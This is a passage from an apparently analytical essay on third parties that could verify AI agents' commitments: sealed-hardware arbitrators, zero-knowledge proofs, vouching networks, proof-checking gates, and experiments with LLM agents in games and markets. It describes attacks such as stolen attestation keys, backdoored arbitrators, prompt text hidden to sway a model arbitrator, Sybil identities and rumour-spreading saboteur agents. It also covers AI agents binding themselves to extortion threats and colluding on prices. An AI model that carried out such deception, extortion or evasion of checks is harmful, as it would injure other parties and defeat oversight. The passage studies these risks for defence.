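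The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles shows one way to verify a commitment while protecting secrets. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it couldn't accept its own proposal because of what Soviet inspectors would see. In the second round of talks, it proposed access to a single factory and devised a sensor for the missiles leaving it. The sensor showed whether a missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of the permitted ones.

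Coe and Vaynman prove that the two states in their model can always reach a deal if monitoring reveals nothing except compliance, however tempting it would be to cheat. The proof relies on one side being able to respond as soon as it detects the other arming, so it doesn't apply to a file exchange that finishes in a moment. But they also suggest a third party that has full access and reports only whether a state is complying, which is very close to Leskelä's arbitrator. In principle, such a third party avoids the conflict between the two requirements, but both states have to believe that it is able and willing to do its job, and either may suspect it of taking sides.

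More powerful examiners don't necessarily help, because technology that improves the monitoring of an agreement can also improve espionage, as *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, extends this to a possible agreement between the United States and China to declare large AI training runs. Even a series of bare compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a rival could store them and analyse them later with better systems. Daley therefore calls for "filterability", meaning that the monitoring system separates the compliance claim from everything else and lets the inspected side verify what the monitor collected, kept and disclosed. Daley considers it still conjecture that anyone can achieve this against a hostile state.

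### An examination inside sealed hardware

A *trusted execution environment* could give A and B something like the missile sensor. It is hardware designed to run a program in isolation, even from the owner of the machine. An examination would go as follows:

1. A and B read the arbitrator's program, including its instructions and the list of things it may output, and both approve it.
2. The operator loads the program into the protected hardware. The processor computes a digital fingerprint of the program and signs it with a secret key built into the chip. This signed evidence is called *attestation*.
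3. A and B each check the signature and confirm that the fingerprint matches the program they approved.
4. Each encrypts its weights and records so that only the program inside the hardware can read them, and sends them in.
5. The program examines both agents and releases only its verdicts.
6. It deletes everything else, including the keys that could decrypt the submissions.

This procedure deals with several of the problems above. The operator can't sell B's weights, because it never sees them. It can't sell a verdict either, because changing the program would change the fingerprint. If the program has no stake in the deal, the operator's wish for peace or profit can't influence the result.

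But attestation only identifies the program; it doesn't show that the program judges well. None of the six steps would detect a backdoor in the approved arbitrator. B could also submit a sincere network for examination and use a different one in Friday's exchange, so B's own machine would have to attest to what it was running then. An arbitrator with vastly more computing power than its subjects might also need a whole data centre of protected hardware.

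A language model could serve as the arbitrator. In one proposal for negotiation, so far only a sketch, each party submits its real limits in ordinary language, such as "we will pause this research if two competitors do". The model looks for terms that everyone could accept, and returns either those terms or a statement that no deal is possible. If it finds none, it deletes the submissions, and with three or more parties nobody learns whose limits prevented a deal. The model is a mediator in the game-theoretic sense, because it proposes terms without checking whether anyone would keep them.

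Using a language model as the arbitrator makes the first step of the procedure weaker. A and B can read the model's instructions, but they can't fully predict how it will act on them, just as they can't fully predict each other. The model may be biased towards one side, and B might hide text in its submission to sway the model. Running several different models and requiring them to agree would reduce these risks.

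Repeated use can also leak secrets. Suppose A and B are negotiating a price, and A submits false limits to see whether a deal is possible. Each answer can rule out half of the remaining range, so ten answers would narrow B's real limit to about a thousandth of the original range. The program therefore has to restrict how often A can ask, and the hardware has to stop the operator from restarting the program to erase its memory of earlier questions.

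The isolation has failed before. In 2018, researchers used a flaw in Intel processors, called Foreshadow, to extract the attestation key from SGX, Intel's protected environment. In 2025, an attack called TEE.fail used a device between the processor and its memory to extract secret keys, in some cases including attestation keys, from newer Intel and AMD systems. With a stolen attestation key, an operator could run any program on ordinary hardware and send A and B false evidence that it was the approved program. A and B would then give the operator their weights and receive whatever verdict the operator chose.

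Physical attacks are particularly worrying between rivals, since whoever houses the machine has the opportunity and a reason to tamper with it. A and B could keep it at a site they both guard, but they would still depend on the company that made the chip and on any government able to pressure that company. Cryptographic methods called *secure multiparty computation* avoid special hardware by letting several parties compute a joint result without revealing their inputs to one another. These methods suit precisely defined calculations better than the open-ended judgment an arbitrator would have to make.

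### Proofs that keep the model secret

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. B could publish a digital fingerprint of its weights and then prove that the network with that fingerprint gave a certain answer to a test question. The arbitrator would know that the answer came from that network without B handing over its weights. This is enough for the simulation tests described earlier, which only require B's outputs.

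If A and B had agreed on an examination program, the arbitrator could also use a zero-knowledge proof to show that running this program on the network with B's fingerprint produced the verdict. A would then not need to trust the operator or the chip. Whoever generated the proof would still have to see B's weights, so the proof would protect A from a false verdict better than it would protect B from a leak.

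Such proofs take a lot of computation. According to Sun and colleagues, existing methods in 2023 could handle networks the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, but took 10 to 20 times the normal running time. At that rate, proving the results of 300 simulated exchanges would take as much computing time as running 3,000 to 6,000 ordinary ones, and today's leading models are far larger than GPT-2. Because proofs took so much computation, most deployed systems in 2023 relied on monitoring and penalties instead. Sun and colleagues warn that these work badly when a single breach can cause a very large loss, which is also when an arbitrator would be most valuable.

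Zero-knowledge proofs can hide the details of a claim, but a promise is no easier to prove with them than with the interactive proofs in the previous section. Daley adds that no such protocol can determine how much remaining risk each side should accept, or who should rule on ambiguous evidence.

### Vouching without a central arbitrator

Agents could avoid putting everyone's secrets in one place by relying on the network Leskelä sketches. In it, agent B vouches for A and C to each other because each already has some reason to trust B. She notes that an agent of roughly equal ability may spot details that another misses because it has a different history and specialities. Agents could sell such assessments alongside their other work, and together they might have enough computing power to judge individual contracts.

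To analyse how B might be paid, Leskelä points to the *Myerson value*, a formula for dividing the gains in a network where only connected agents can cooperate. Imagine the agents joining one at a time, in every possible order, and give each the average amount that its arrival adds. Suppose a deal between A and C is worth 2 units in total and needs B to vouch. Nothing is possible until all three have joined, so whoever comes last adds the full 2 units. Each agent is last in a third of the orders and therefore gets 0.67. Other networks divide the 2 units differently:

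| How A and C are connected | Each voucher gets | A and C each get |
|---|---|---|
| They trust each other directly | – | 1.00 |
| Through B | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Through either B or D | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Through B and D in a chain | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When two agents compete to vouch, their pay falls sharply, while a longer chain of vouching agents leaves less for the agents that are trading. The formula sets each agent's share but does not force A and C to pay.

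It also gives B a poor incentive. B earns its 0.67 only if the deal goes ahead, so it has the same reason as Kydd's peace-loving mediator to declare everybody trustworthy. A and C could remove that motive by paying B the same amount whatever it reports, but B might still be tempted to take a bribe from C. They could also require B to put up a stake that it loses if C defects. For B to vouch only when it is at least 90% sure of C, the stake has to be ten times the fee, or 6.7 units. Somebody would also have to hold the stake and decide when B has lost it, which would bring back part of an enforcer's job.

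A more basic threat is a *Sybil attack*, in which one party pretends to be many. Sun and colleagues think that AI agents are more susceptible to this than people are, and that relying on identity checks to prevent collusion among them is impractical. If five independent vouchers each wrongly accept 20% of insincere agents, all five will accept the same one only about 0.03% of the time, but if C secretly runs all five, they will accept C every time.

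The Myerson value even rewards this kind of deception. If B poses as two agents, so that A and C seem to need a chain of two vouchers, B's share of the deal's 2 units rises from 0.67 to 1. If it poses as three, its share rises to 1.2.

A can partly protect itself by ignoring the number of vouchers and counting only chains that begin with agents it can assess itself. If those agents are B and D, C can invent a hundred identities but still has to persuade B or D to trust one of them. A's safety then depends on how carefully B and D choose whom to trust, and on whether C can bribe either of them.

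## How does it compare with third parties that control actions?

Researchers have tested several kinds of third party on groups of AI agents, but these third parties carry out, penalise or block actions, and none judges what an agent intends. The results show how well the alternatives to an arbitrator work, but provide only indirect evidence about the arbitrator itself.

### Mediators and contracts in simple games

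After finding that most models defect in one-shot dilemmas, Tewolde and colleagues gave the same models several ways to cooperate. They tested six configurations: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without written reasoning. Besides the prisoner's dilemma, the models played three games:

- In the *public goods game*, three players each decide whether to pay into a pot, which grows before all three share it equally.
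- In the *trust game*, one player decides whether to invest with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.
- In the *traveller's dilemma*, two players each name a price between $2 and $5. Both receive the lower price, and if the prices differ, the player who named the higher one also pays the other $2.

One of the mechanisms was a mediator in the game-theoretic sense, which acts for agents that delegate to it:

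1. Each agent proposes a rule that tells the mediator what to play, depending on how many agents delegate.
2. The agents vote for all the rules they approve of, and the most popular one wins.
3. Each agent sees the winning rule and either delegates or chooses its own action.
4. The mediator plays for the agents that delegated.

The rule from the first section, under which the mediator cooperates only if both agents delegate, would suit the file exchange. But the mediator would need A's files to act for A.

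Another mechanism was a contract that moves points between the agents according to what they do. Suppose A and B agree that any agent that sends padding to an honest partner must give that partner 1.5 points. If B cooperates, A now gets 2 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 1.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperation is then the dominant action for both agents, whatever they intended beforehand. The contract needs somebody who can recognise padding and transfer the points, and in the experiment the software did both without error.

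The other two mechanisms were repetition, in which agents played with the same partner each round, and reputation, in which they met a new partner each round and saw a record of that partner's recent actions. The table gives average payoffs over the four games, on the same scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates).

| Mechanism | All six configurations equally common | After selection |
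|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including the records of earlier partners | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column comes from a calculation in which the more successful models gradually replace the others, as they might if users switched to whichever agent earned them most. This selection makes cooperation almost universal with repetition, mediation or contracts, but removes the little cooperation there was without a mechanism. Tewolde and colleagues could not run the calculation for reputation.

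Mediation did worse than contracts at first because two of the models used it badly. Both Gemini configurations averaged about 0.86 with a mediator, while GPT-4o averaged 0.24. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as its best move but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Contracts were easier for the weaker models, since the right action was usually obvious once everyone had accepted the terms. Contracts could also divide the gains unevenly. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned from full cooperation, because other players paid it. Claude averaged only 0.56.

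Reputation is the mechanism most like an arbitrator because it only gives agents information about one another, and it helped least. Tewolde and colleagues prove that selfish players could in theory sustain full cooperation with any of these mechanisms, so reputation's weaker results come from how the models behaved. They cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record, and giving them more history made matters worse. Models might make better use of an arbitrator's verdict, which would be simpler than a history and would concern the deal at hand. But even an accurate verdict would help only if they responded to it sensibly, and they often failed to do that with accurate records.

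### A market with planted cheats

Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, simulated a market in which agents could look for other partners and take their time over an offer, which they can't do in a one-shot game. All 18 agents ran on the language model DeepSeek-V3 and were instructed to care only about their own utility. Each agent made one of three goods. It lost 1 unit of utility for every item it made and gained 3 units for every item of the other two goods that it consumed. Each agent bartered with a fixed group of seven to nine neighbours, and could accept an offer, refuse it, or take the goods and send nothing back.

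The market ran for 200 rounds. After round 50, Ng and Shen added agents that always cheated: four at first, eight by round 101 and 16 by round 151, when they made up almost half the market. The agents could talk to each other under all eight arrangements. The table shows the average total utility of an honest agent over all the rounds.

| Arrangement | How it worked | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A neutral system completed a trade if both sides delegated it | 1556 |
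| Changing partners | Agents could drop neighbours and ask for new ones | 1352 |
| Automatic regulator | Repeated misconduct led to warnings, fines and suspension | 1288 |
| Communication only | Agents relied on talk and their own memory | 1209 |
| Contracts | An agent that broke a signed contract paid 6 units | 1130 |
| Public reputation | Everyone could see a score based on past trades | 1105 |
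| Complaints court | Victims could pay to bring a case | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | Any agent could spend 1 unit to take 3 from another | 685 |

When both sides delegated a trade to the mediator, neither could cheat. Agents used it for 58% of trades, and nobody cheated in the rest. Ng and Shen suggest that the option of mediation deterred cheating in direct trades. Alternatively, agents may have traded directly only with partners they already trusted and sent doubtful trades to the mediator. Honest agents did slightly better as the number of cheats grew, with 359 units in the first 50 rounds and 407 in the last 50. With communication only, they went from 318 units to 283.

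The court and the sanctions failed because they depended on agents paying to punish others. A victim paid 1 unit to file a complaint and received 3 if it won, but paid a further fine of 2 if the complaint failed, so filing was worthwhile for a victim more than 60% sure of winning. A public ledger recorded the trades, so real victims should often have been that sure. Yet few brought cases, unlike the traders in the law merchant model described earlier, who appeal whenever the damages cover the cost. The automatic regulator also punished cheats, but it charged victims nothing, and honest agents did better with it than with communication alone.

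Contracts, the best mechanism in the simple games before selection, did slightly worse here than having no mechanism. The studies differ in several ways that could explain this:

- **What agents did without a mechanism.** In the one-shot games nearly everyone defected, so contracts had a lot to improve. In the market, agents met the same neighbours again and remembered how they had behaved, so communication only was already a form of repetition.
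- **The effort a contract took.** In the games, one vote chose a contract for everybody. In the market, each pair had to propose, review and sign one, and could trade without it. Agents rejected or ignored about 30% of the 4,817 contracts that others proposed. They completed only 2,717 trades, against 12,563 with communication only.
- **How reliable contracts were.** Agents broke 21% of the contracts that came due, despite the penalty. A payment afterwards deters a breach only if the agent takes it into account when it acts.
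- **Chance.** Ng and Shen ran each arrangement once, so the gap between 1130 and 1209 may mean nothing. In a later run with mediation, they replaced the programmed cheats with language models told to sabotage the market, and honest agents' utility rose by 14%. They think the clumsy saboteurs gave the others more to trade with, but a single run can't rule out luck.

Mediation's 29% lead over communication alone is larger than these differences, though it too comes from only one run of each. It is also consistent with the results from the simple games. Public reputation again did poorly, which is a second reason to doubt that better information about partners is enough for current models.

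### Rumours about intentions

Ng and Shen then rewrote the saboteurs' instructions several times, looking for an attack that would break the mediated market. General accusations did little, because honest agents could check them against the ledger. The most damaging version reduced honest agents' utility by 13.3%. In it, a saboteur mentioned a real trade between two honest agents and added a claim that neither could check, for instance that one of them was saving its best offers for somebody else. Saboteurs sent 1,099 such messages. In the first 50 rounds of the attack, there were 28.5% fewer trades between honest agents than in the run against programmed cheats.

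The saboteurs also made 766 tempting offers that they never meant to honour, and the experiment did not separate the effects of the two tactics, so the rumours may not have caused all of the damage. But the rumours targeted an agent's choice of trading partner. A mediator can't help with that choice, though it can guarantee a trade once both agents have agreed to it. An arbitrator might help, since it could report whether a partner would keep its word. However, an agent breaks no promise by saving its best offers for someone else, so a report confined to commitments would not have addressed the rumours.

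### A gate that asks for proof

The mediator in these experiments could guarantee a trade because the software controlled all the goods. Ciliberto and colleagues designed Proof-Carrying Contracts to give people similar control over an agent that uses real tools, such as email and payments. In their main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract limits spending to €2,000 including fees, allows the passport to go only to the consulate, and requires every hotel to have a rating of at least 7 out of 10. The agency earns €300 if it finishes within 30 days, and otherwise the family gets that money back.

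The agency's agent runs inside a gate called the Airlock, which holds the passport and the €300. The agent can affect the outside world only through the Airlock's tools, and it has to attach a proof to every request to use one. A session might go like this:

1. The agent tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so the agent can't prove that the booking is allowed, and the gate refuses it.
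2. The agent asks for a rating. A language model that both parties chose when they signed the contract gives the hotel 5. The agent asks again and gets the same recorded answer.
3. The agent books the Hotel Aurora, which has a rating of 8, for €900.
4. An email asks the agent to send the passport to an address that the contract doesn't allow. The agent tries to comply, and the gate refuses.
5. The agent claims its fee before the visa has arrived, and the gate refuses again. Once the consulate grants the visa and all three nights have bookings, the agent can prove that the job is complete, and the Airlock pays without asking the family.

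The gate never finds out that the agent wanted a commission or that the email was a trick. It writes down the statement that the agent has to prove and checks the proof. Let C(s) mean that a state of affairs s satisfies the contract, and let v be what the agent can see. The Airlock also has a model of each tool, D(a, s, s′), which lists every state s′ that could arise during action a if it starts in state s. Leaving aside some details, the agent must prove that

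if s looks like v, C(s) holds and D(a, s, s′) holds, then C(s′) holds,

for every s and s′. Suppose the agent has already committed €900 and requests a booking that can cost at most €1,000. Spending can't go above €1,900, so a proof exists. If the booking could cost €1,200, spending might reach €2,100, and the agent can't prove a false statement. The proof also has to allow for changes that may happen while the gate is checking it, such as a hotel cancelling a room.

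The agent has to find a proof about only its next action, and the gate only checks that proof. The proof is valid no matter which message led the agent to attempt the action. This is a much weaker requirement than proving that the agent will keep its word, because that proof would have to cover every message the agent might receive.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's conditions then hold at every moment while the contract is running, even if the agent is malicious. They have also written the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check them. The result depends on seven assumptions, and any of them could fail in the travel example:

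| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The checker accepts only valid proofs | A faulty proof gets a booking past the spending limit |
| The tool models include everything that an action can cause | A hotel adds a charge that the model left out |
| The gate's own routines start the contract correctly and keep to it | The gate lets the contract run past its deadline |
| The gate runs as designed | Somebody changes the price after the gate has checked the proof |
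| The records match the world | The records show a passport as undisclosed after someone has leaked it |
| The conditions express what the parties want | The agent books a flight and a hotel for different dates |
| The agent can act only through the gate | The agent sends a message over another connection |

The assumptions don't include the agent's honesty, so the parties can check them once and reuse the work for other agents. They can use attestation to confirm which program the gate is running. For assumptions the parties can't prove, Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that they agree before signing on who is responsible for each one and what happens if it fails. If the agreed remedy is compensation, an enforcer may be needed to make the responsible party pay.

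### Promises that a gate cannot secure

A gate could solve part of the file exchange problem by holding both agents' files and releasing them together, so that neither agent could take the other's results and send nothing. Someone would still need to determine whether the files contained real results. Ciliberto and colleagues let the parties appoint an expert to answer such questions, like the model that rated the hotels, and the contract treats the expert's recorded answer as true. Unlike an arbitrator, which would examine B itself, the expert would examine B's file.

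For many contracts, the file should be easier to judge than B's decision, because the file exists when the expert examines it, whereas B may not have decided yet. But an agent can prepare a file to impress the expert, and if padding fools the expert, the gate will release it. Evidence that B intended to send padding would then be useful, if an arbitrator could get it. The two third parties could work together, with the arbitrator judging the agents and the gate keeping the exchange simultaneous.

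The gate also can't make an agent act. It can block a bad booking and withhold the fee, but if the travel agent stops working, the family gets its money back and has no trip, which is a reasonable outcome for a holiday. But suppose B promises to help A if a third agent attacks. If B does nothing, the gate has no action to block, and a refund won't make up for the help A needed.

Promises about an agent's general conduct are even harder for a gate to enforce. If B promises not to attack A, the gate has to control everything B could use for an attack, including its other copies, its money and any machines it could rent. The assumption that an agent acts only through the gate is realistic for a program hired to book a trip, because the client decides which tools it gets. A powerful agent with its own hardware would have to give up nearly all its independence to meet that assumption, and Leskelä's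 proposal was meant for such agents. An arbitrator would leave B in control of its hardware and tools, but would still have to examine them.

Even where a gate can cover the promise, it may be impractical. An agent that can't find a proof in time can't act, however harmless the action. This is similar to an arbitrator wrongly rejecting a sincere agent, except that it can happen at every step. A gate that controls every tool can also fail to keep information secret if the agent's model runs on another company's servers, because that company receives whatever the agent sees.

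The evidence for the gate is so far mathematical. Ciliberto and colleagues leave it to later work to measure how often agents find the proofs they need, what resources this takes and whether the contracts express what people want. They say such a test should count completed tasks as well as violations, because a gate that refused every action would allow no violations. Their framework currently covers one agent under one contract, and they plan to treat several agents with shared resources separately.

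### What systems in use check

Most of the parts for a gate already exist, and some are in wide use for other purposes. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey published in August 2026, reports that trusted hardware helps build nearly half of the blocks on Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains. Agents use such systems far less. The survey concludes that meaningful integration of AI and blockchain technology is at a very early stage. It mentions pilot projects for payments by agents, but finds that cryptocurrency lacks significant traction in payments generally and that its supporters still need to show in figures why agents should prefer it.

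These systems can confirm which program produced an output and where data came from. They can show, for example, that a weather report came from a certain website, but not whether the report is right. ERC-8004, the agent registry mentioned in the first section, has a validation registry that records the results of outside validators' checks on an agent's work, such as repeating a calculation. These checks can catch bad work after it is done, but they do not establish whether the agent will keep a future promise.

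Legal institutions are also preparing for deals between agents. The American Arbitration Association's *The Missing Layer in AI-Driven Commerce* (2026) presents a framework by the association's president, Bridget McCormack, and David Fischer of the company Integra Ledger for establishing who is behind an agent's action, on whose behalf they are acting, what the parties agreed, and how far the agent's authority extended. These facts help a legal arbitrator decide which person or company should answer for a deal. They don't establish whether the agent meant to keep the deal, though that may not matter in a dispute between companies. The framework is a proposal, and McCormack and Fischer expect several technical and legal mechanisms to be needed together.

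Whether anyone can require such checks depends on who governs the agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes three situations. An organisation that runs all the agents in a system can impose a gate. Several organisations that share a platform can agree on one, though none can then change the rules alone. On the open internet, agents may meet with no central authority over them, and controls depend on public infrastructure and collective action. Many organisations already use agents internally, for instance to process documents or write code, but agents from different organisations are only beginning to deal with each other. Gates are therefore easiest to introduce where most agents work today, inside a single organisation. In the multipolar world that Leskelä describes, every agent would have to consent to a gate, just as it would to an arbitrator's examination, and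 the gate would require it to give up control of its actions as well as its secrets.

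## Could it also make threats and harmful alliances credible?

An arbitrator establishes only whether an agent will do what it says, and the agent may say it will cause harm. Unlike a gate, an arbitrator doesn't control what the agent does. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, treats both threats and promises as conditional strategic moves. A promise offers something good if the other side complies, and a threat announces something bad if it doesn't. In both cases the listener needs to know whether the speaker will follow through, and an arbitrator could find out by the same examination. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of what can go wrong when AI agents interact, calls the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use" for this reason.

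### How a bluff becomes a threat

*Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example. Alice and Bob each have $10,000 and care only about money. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money, and pressing it would cost her $500. She demands $1,000 from him not to press it.

If Bob refuses, Alice gains nothing by pressing the button and loses $500. Bob knows this, so he ignores her. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, considers most threats implausible because carrying them out would harm the threatener. He lists four remedies: the threatener can bind itself irrevocably, stake something it would lose by backing down, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational.

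An arbitrator would help with the first of these. Suppose Alice, an AI agent, modifies herself so that she will press the button if Bob doesn't pay. Bob can't see the change, but the arbitrator can examine Alice and certify that she will carry out her threat. Bob must then choose between losing $1,000 and losing $10,000, so he pays. Alice earns $1,000 and never presses the button. Binding herself is worthwhile as long as the chance that Bob will pay is more than one-third.

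The arbitrator doesn't need to be very accurate for this to work. Bob should pay if he thinks Alice is more than 10% likely to press the button, because he would lose ten times what she demands. If only 5% of agents that make such threats would carry them out, Bob ignores them all without an arbitrator. The arbitrator from earlier sections accepts 90% of sincere agents and 20% of insincere ones. About 19% of the threats it certifies are therefore sincere, so Bob pays whenever he sees a certificate. An arbitrator that is far too unreliable for a deal in which betrayal would be disastrous could still be reliable enough for extortion.

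Verification can also protect victims from bluffs. If 15% of threats are sincere and Bob can't tell which, he pays every time. With a perfect arbitrator that certifies sincere threats, he can ignore the rest and pay only 15% of the time. But the benefit may not last, because bluffers would then have a reason to bind themselves as Alice did.

### Declining to look

Leskelä thinks that verification would favour promises over threats, because many ways of showing one's intentions require work from the other party. A trading partner has a reason to do that work, but a target of extortion doesn't, and may prefer not to learn more about the threat. An agent could still bind itself to a threat that nobody has verified, but that would be unwise, because the threat can't influence a target that doesn't believe it.

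This reply works best when verification takes the target a lot of work. The arbitrator is supposed to remove that work by examining Alice, so that Bob only has to read a verdict. Making promises easier to check therefore weakens the protection that Leskelä describes.

Bob may also be unable to avoid learning the verdict. If the arbitrator publishes its reports, his customers and allies will see this one and may tell him about it or press him to pay. If reports reach him privately, he can't ignore them all without losing the trade that depends on them. He could have a simple program discard threats before he sees them, but the program would need to recognise them.

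Even if Bob can avoid reading the verdict, that won't deter Alice unless she believes he will avoid it. Once she has bound herself, he does better by reading it and paying than by risking his $10,000. Alice can foresee this, so to deter her, Bob has to bind himself in advance never to pay, and she has to know that he has done so. The arbitrator could certify this commitment too. Alice would then have no reason to bind herself, because she would lose $500 and gain nothing.

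*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* says that agents can use commitments to defend themselves against threats as well as to make them, and compares the defence to a state's refusal to negotiate with terrorists. Such a state may sacrifice some lives to save more later. Similarly, Bob's defence works only if he would really give up his $10,000 when somebody tested it. He must also commit before Alice does, because if she has already bound herself when he commits, she presses the button and both lose.

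### Refusing to certify

Leskelä's other safeguard is to give the arbitrator minimal non-aggression principles, so that nobody can use it for extortion. She compares this to human contracts, since a kidnapper could hardly hire a lawyer to draw up an enforceable contract binding him to kill his hostages unless he gets what he wants. She expects these principles to benefit the participants on average, because extortion destroys value.

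The total loss from these threats depends on how often victims refuse. When Bob pays, Alice gains the $1,000 he loses, so there is no combined loss. When he refuses and Alice presses the button, they lose $10,500 between them. If 95% of victims pay, the average threat earns the threatener $925 and costs the victim $1,450, a combined loss of $525. An agent that expects to be on each side equally often should therefore want the ban, while one that expects to be the threatener in more than about 61% of such encounters should oppose it. The most powerful agents, whose support the arbitrator most needs, may well expect to make threats that often.

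A ban would also be hard to apply, because an agent can disguise a threat as something else:

- **As a promise.** In a ransomware attack, a hacker locks up the victim's data and offers to restore it for money. The victim wants to know whether the hacker will keep that promise, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that a credible commitment to restore the data would make ransomware more effective. The harm has already happened, so the hacker needs no certified threat, and the victim has every reason to look at the verdict.
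- **As a contract with somebody else.** Alice could promise an accomplice, Carol, that she will delete certain files on Friday unless Carol has received $1,000 by then. Both parties consent, and nothing in the contract shows that the files are Bob's.
- **As a good character.** If the arbitrator reports that Alice always does what she says, she can threaten Bob without asking for another certificate.

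To stop the first two, the arbitrator would have to investigate the circumstances of a contract as well as the parties' sincerity. To stop the third, it would have to limit each report to one contract and so lose the savings from using one examination for many deals.

It would also need a definition of a threat. One possible test is whether the announced action would leave the target worse off than if the other agent had never dealt with it. By this test, Alice's button is a threat. An agent that says "I will sell you my results for 9 units or not at all" is not making a threat, however high the price, because refusing leaves the buyer where it started. But suppose A has supplied B with computing power for years, B has built its business around it, and A now says that it will stop unless B pays double. If A stops, B may be no worse off than if they had never met, but much worse off than it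 was last month. A and B will disagree about whether this is a hard bargain or extortion, and examining A's intentions cannot settle the question.

Even a strict ban would not stop every credible threat. Leskelä makes an exception for simple automatic mechanisms, which suit destructive threats well but may be too crude for complex trades. One example is the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, which was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch even if an attack incapacitated the country's leaders. An agent with such a mechanism doesn't need an arbitrator to make a simple threat credible. An arbitrator that certified threats would matter more for complicated demands, such as "change your research programme in these twelve ways", where somebody has to judge whether the target complied.

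### Racing to commit first

Alice and Bob each gain by binding themselves before the other does. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) generalises this to agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences. He calls such agents bullies because they threaten others when they expect to get away with it, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless they worry enough about their reputation. Whoever commits first can therefore control how the others behave.

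Which agent commits "first" depends on which commitments each has learned about when it makes its own choice, not necessarily on which acts earlier. Agents would do better collectively if they all studied the world and one another before committing, but each gains by committing sooner, when it knows less and is more likely to make a mistake.

Kokotajlo describes two AI systems that each resolve, early on, to resist and heavily punish bullying. Both count a demand for more than a fair split as bullying, but they use different standard definitions of fair. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain.

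Suppose A and B have to divide 10 units of computing power. A can use all 10, B can use only 5, and neither gets anything without an agreement. The Nash solution gives them 5 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A 6.67 and B 3.33, so that each gets two-thirds of its maximum. If A has bound itself to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, each demands what it considers fair, sees the other as a bully and starts the punishment. An arbitrator would correctly report that both are sincere.

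Kokotajlo argues that the stakes justify more work on preventing this, though he doesn't claim it is the likely outcome. He thinks AI systems may be more prone to it than people because they can bind themselves by altering their own code, and because some may be hard to retaliate against.

A shared arbitrator could prevent some of these collisions by speeding up verification. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes two AI systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. Because verification takes time, each commits before it can see that the other has. If each system commits at a random moment within a ten-day period and verification takes five days, there is a 75% chance that both commit before seeing the other's commitment. If verification takes one day, the chance falls to 19%.

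But faster verification also makes committing first more valuable, because the other side will learn of the commitment in time to give way. If the agents respond by committing within two days instead of ten, the chance of a collision returns to 75% even with one-day verification, and the agents have less time to think.

The arbitrator would need rules about timing to slow the race. It could keep every commitment confidential until all the parties had submitted theirs, then return any that were incompatible. It could also impose a waiting period during which agents can withdraw. But Center on Long-Term Risk points out that if an agent will revoke its demand when it meets an incompatible one, others can exploit this by demanding more, so the agent may prefer a commitment it can't revoke. *Commitment and Extortion* (Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer, 2007) avoids inconsistent commitments in its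 model by assuming that the players commit in a fixed order. An arbitrator could impose an order too, but agents would then compete to go first.

Another option is to certify only joint agreements, never one side's demand. *Bilateral Commitment* (Bade, Haeringer and Renou, 2006) gives this some theoretical support by showing that when two players can each commit but can't sign a binding agreement, the outcomes they can reach are generally inefficient.

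These rules don't affect an agent that binds itself before it approaches the arbitrator. If B has already rebuilt itself to accept nothing less than 60%, the arbitrator can refuse to publish that fact, but any honest examination of whether B will accept an equal split would reveal it. The arbitrator could therefore slow the race only if agents had few other ways to make a commitment visible, and if they had no other way, the arbitrator itself would be causing the race.

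An arbitrator might do more good by making failed threats less harmful. The Center on Long-Term Risk studies *surrogate goals*, a kind of safe Pareto improvement. For example, Bob could come to care about keeping a worthless digital token as much as he cares about his $10,000. If destroying the token is cheaper for Alice than pressing the button, she threatens the token instead. Bob is as likely to pay as before, so neither side loses bargaining power, but carrying out the threat destroys only a token. Alice has to believe that Bob really cares about the token, which an arbitrator could verify. Surrogate goals arguably work only if agents adopt them before making other bargaining commitments.

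### Agreements against outsiders

Some harmful contracts contain no threat, and every party signs willingly. Suppose A and B set prices for two rival shops and face the same payoffs as in the file exchange, where keeping prices high counts as cooperation and undercutting counts as defection. An arbitrator that can secure an honest trade in research results can then secure a cartel in the same way. The cartel contract raises each shop's payoff from 1 to 2, but if customers lose 3 units in total from high prices, the shops and customers together are 1 unit worse off. The arbitrator can't tell the cartel contract from the research contract by looking at the parties' payoffs or their sincerity.

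Pricing algorithms may already collude without an arbitrator. German petrol stations began widely adopting adaptive pricing software in 2017. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* reports research by Assad and colleagues which found that adoption raised margins by 9% in non-monopoly markets and by 28% in markets with two competitors. Petrol stations display their prices and compete every day, so each can soon respond to a rival's price cut with its own. An arbitrator would make more difference where cheating is secret or the parties meet only once, as when firms submit sealed bids for a large contract. The buyer's main protection in that case may be that the bidders don't trust one another.

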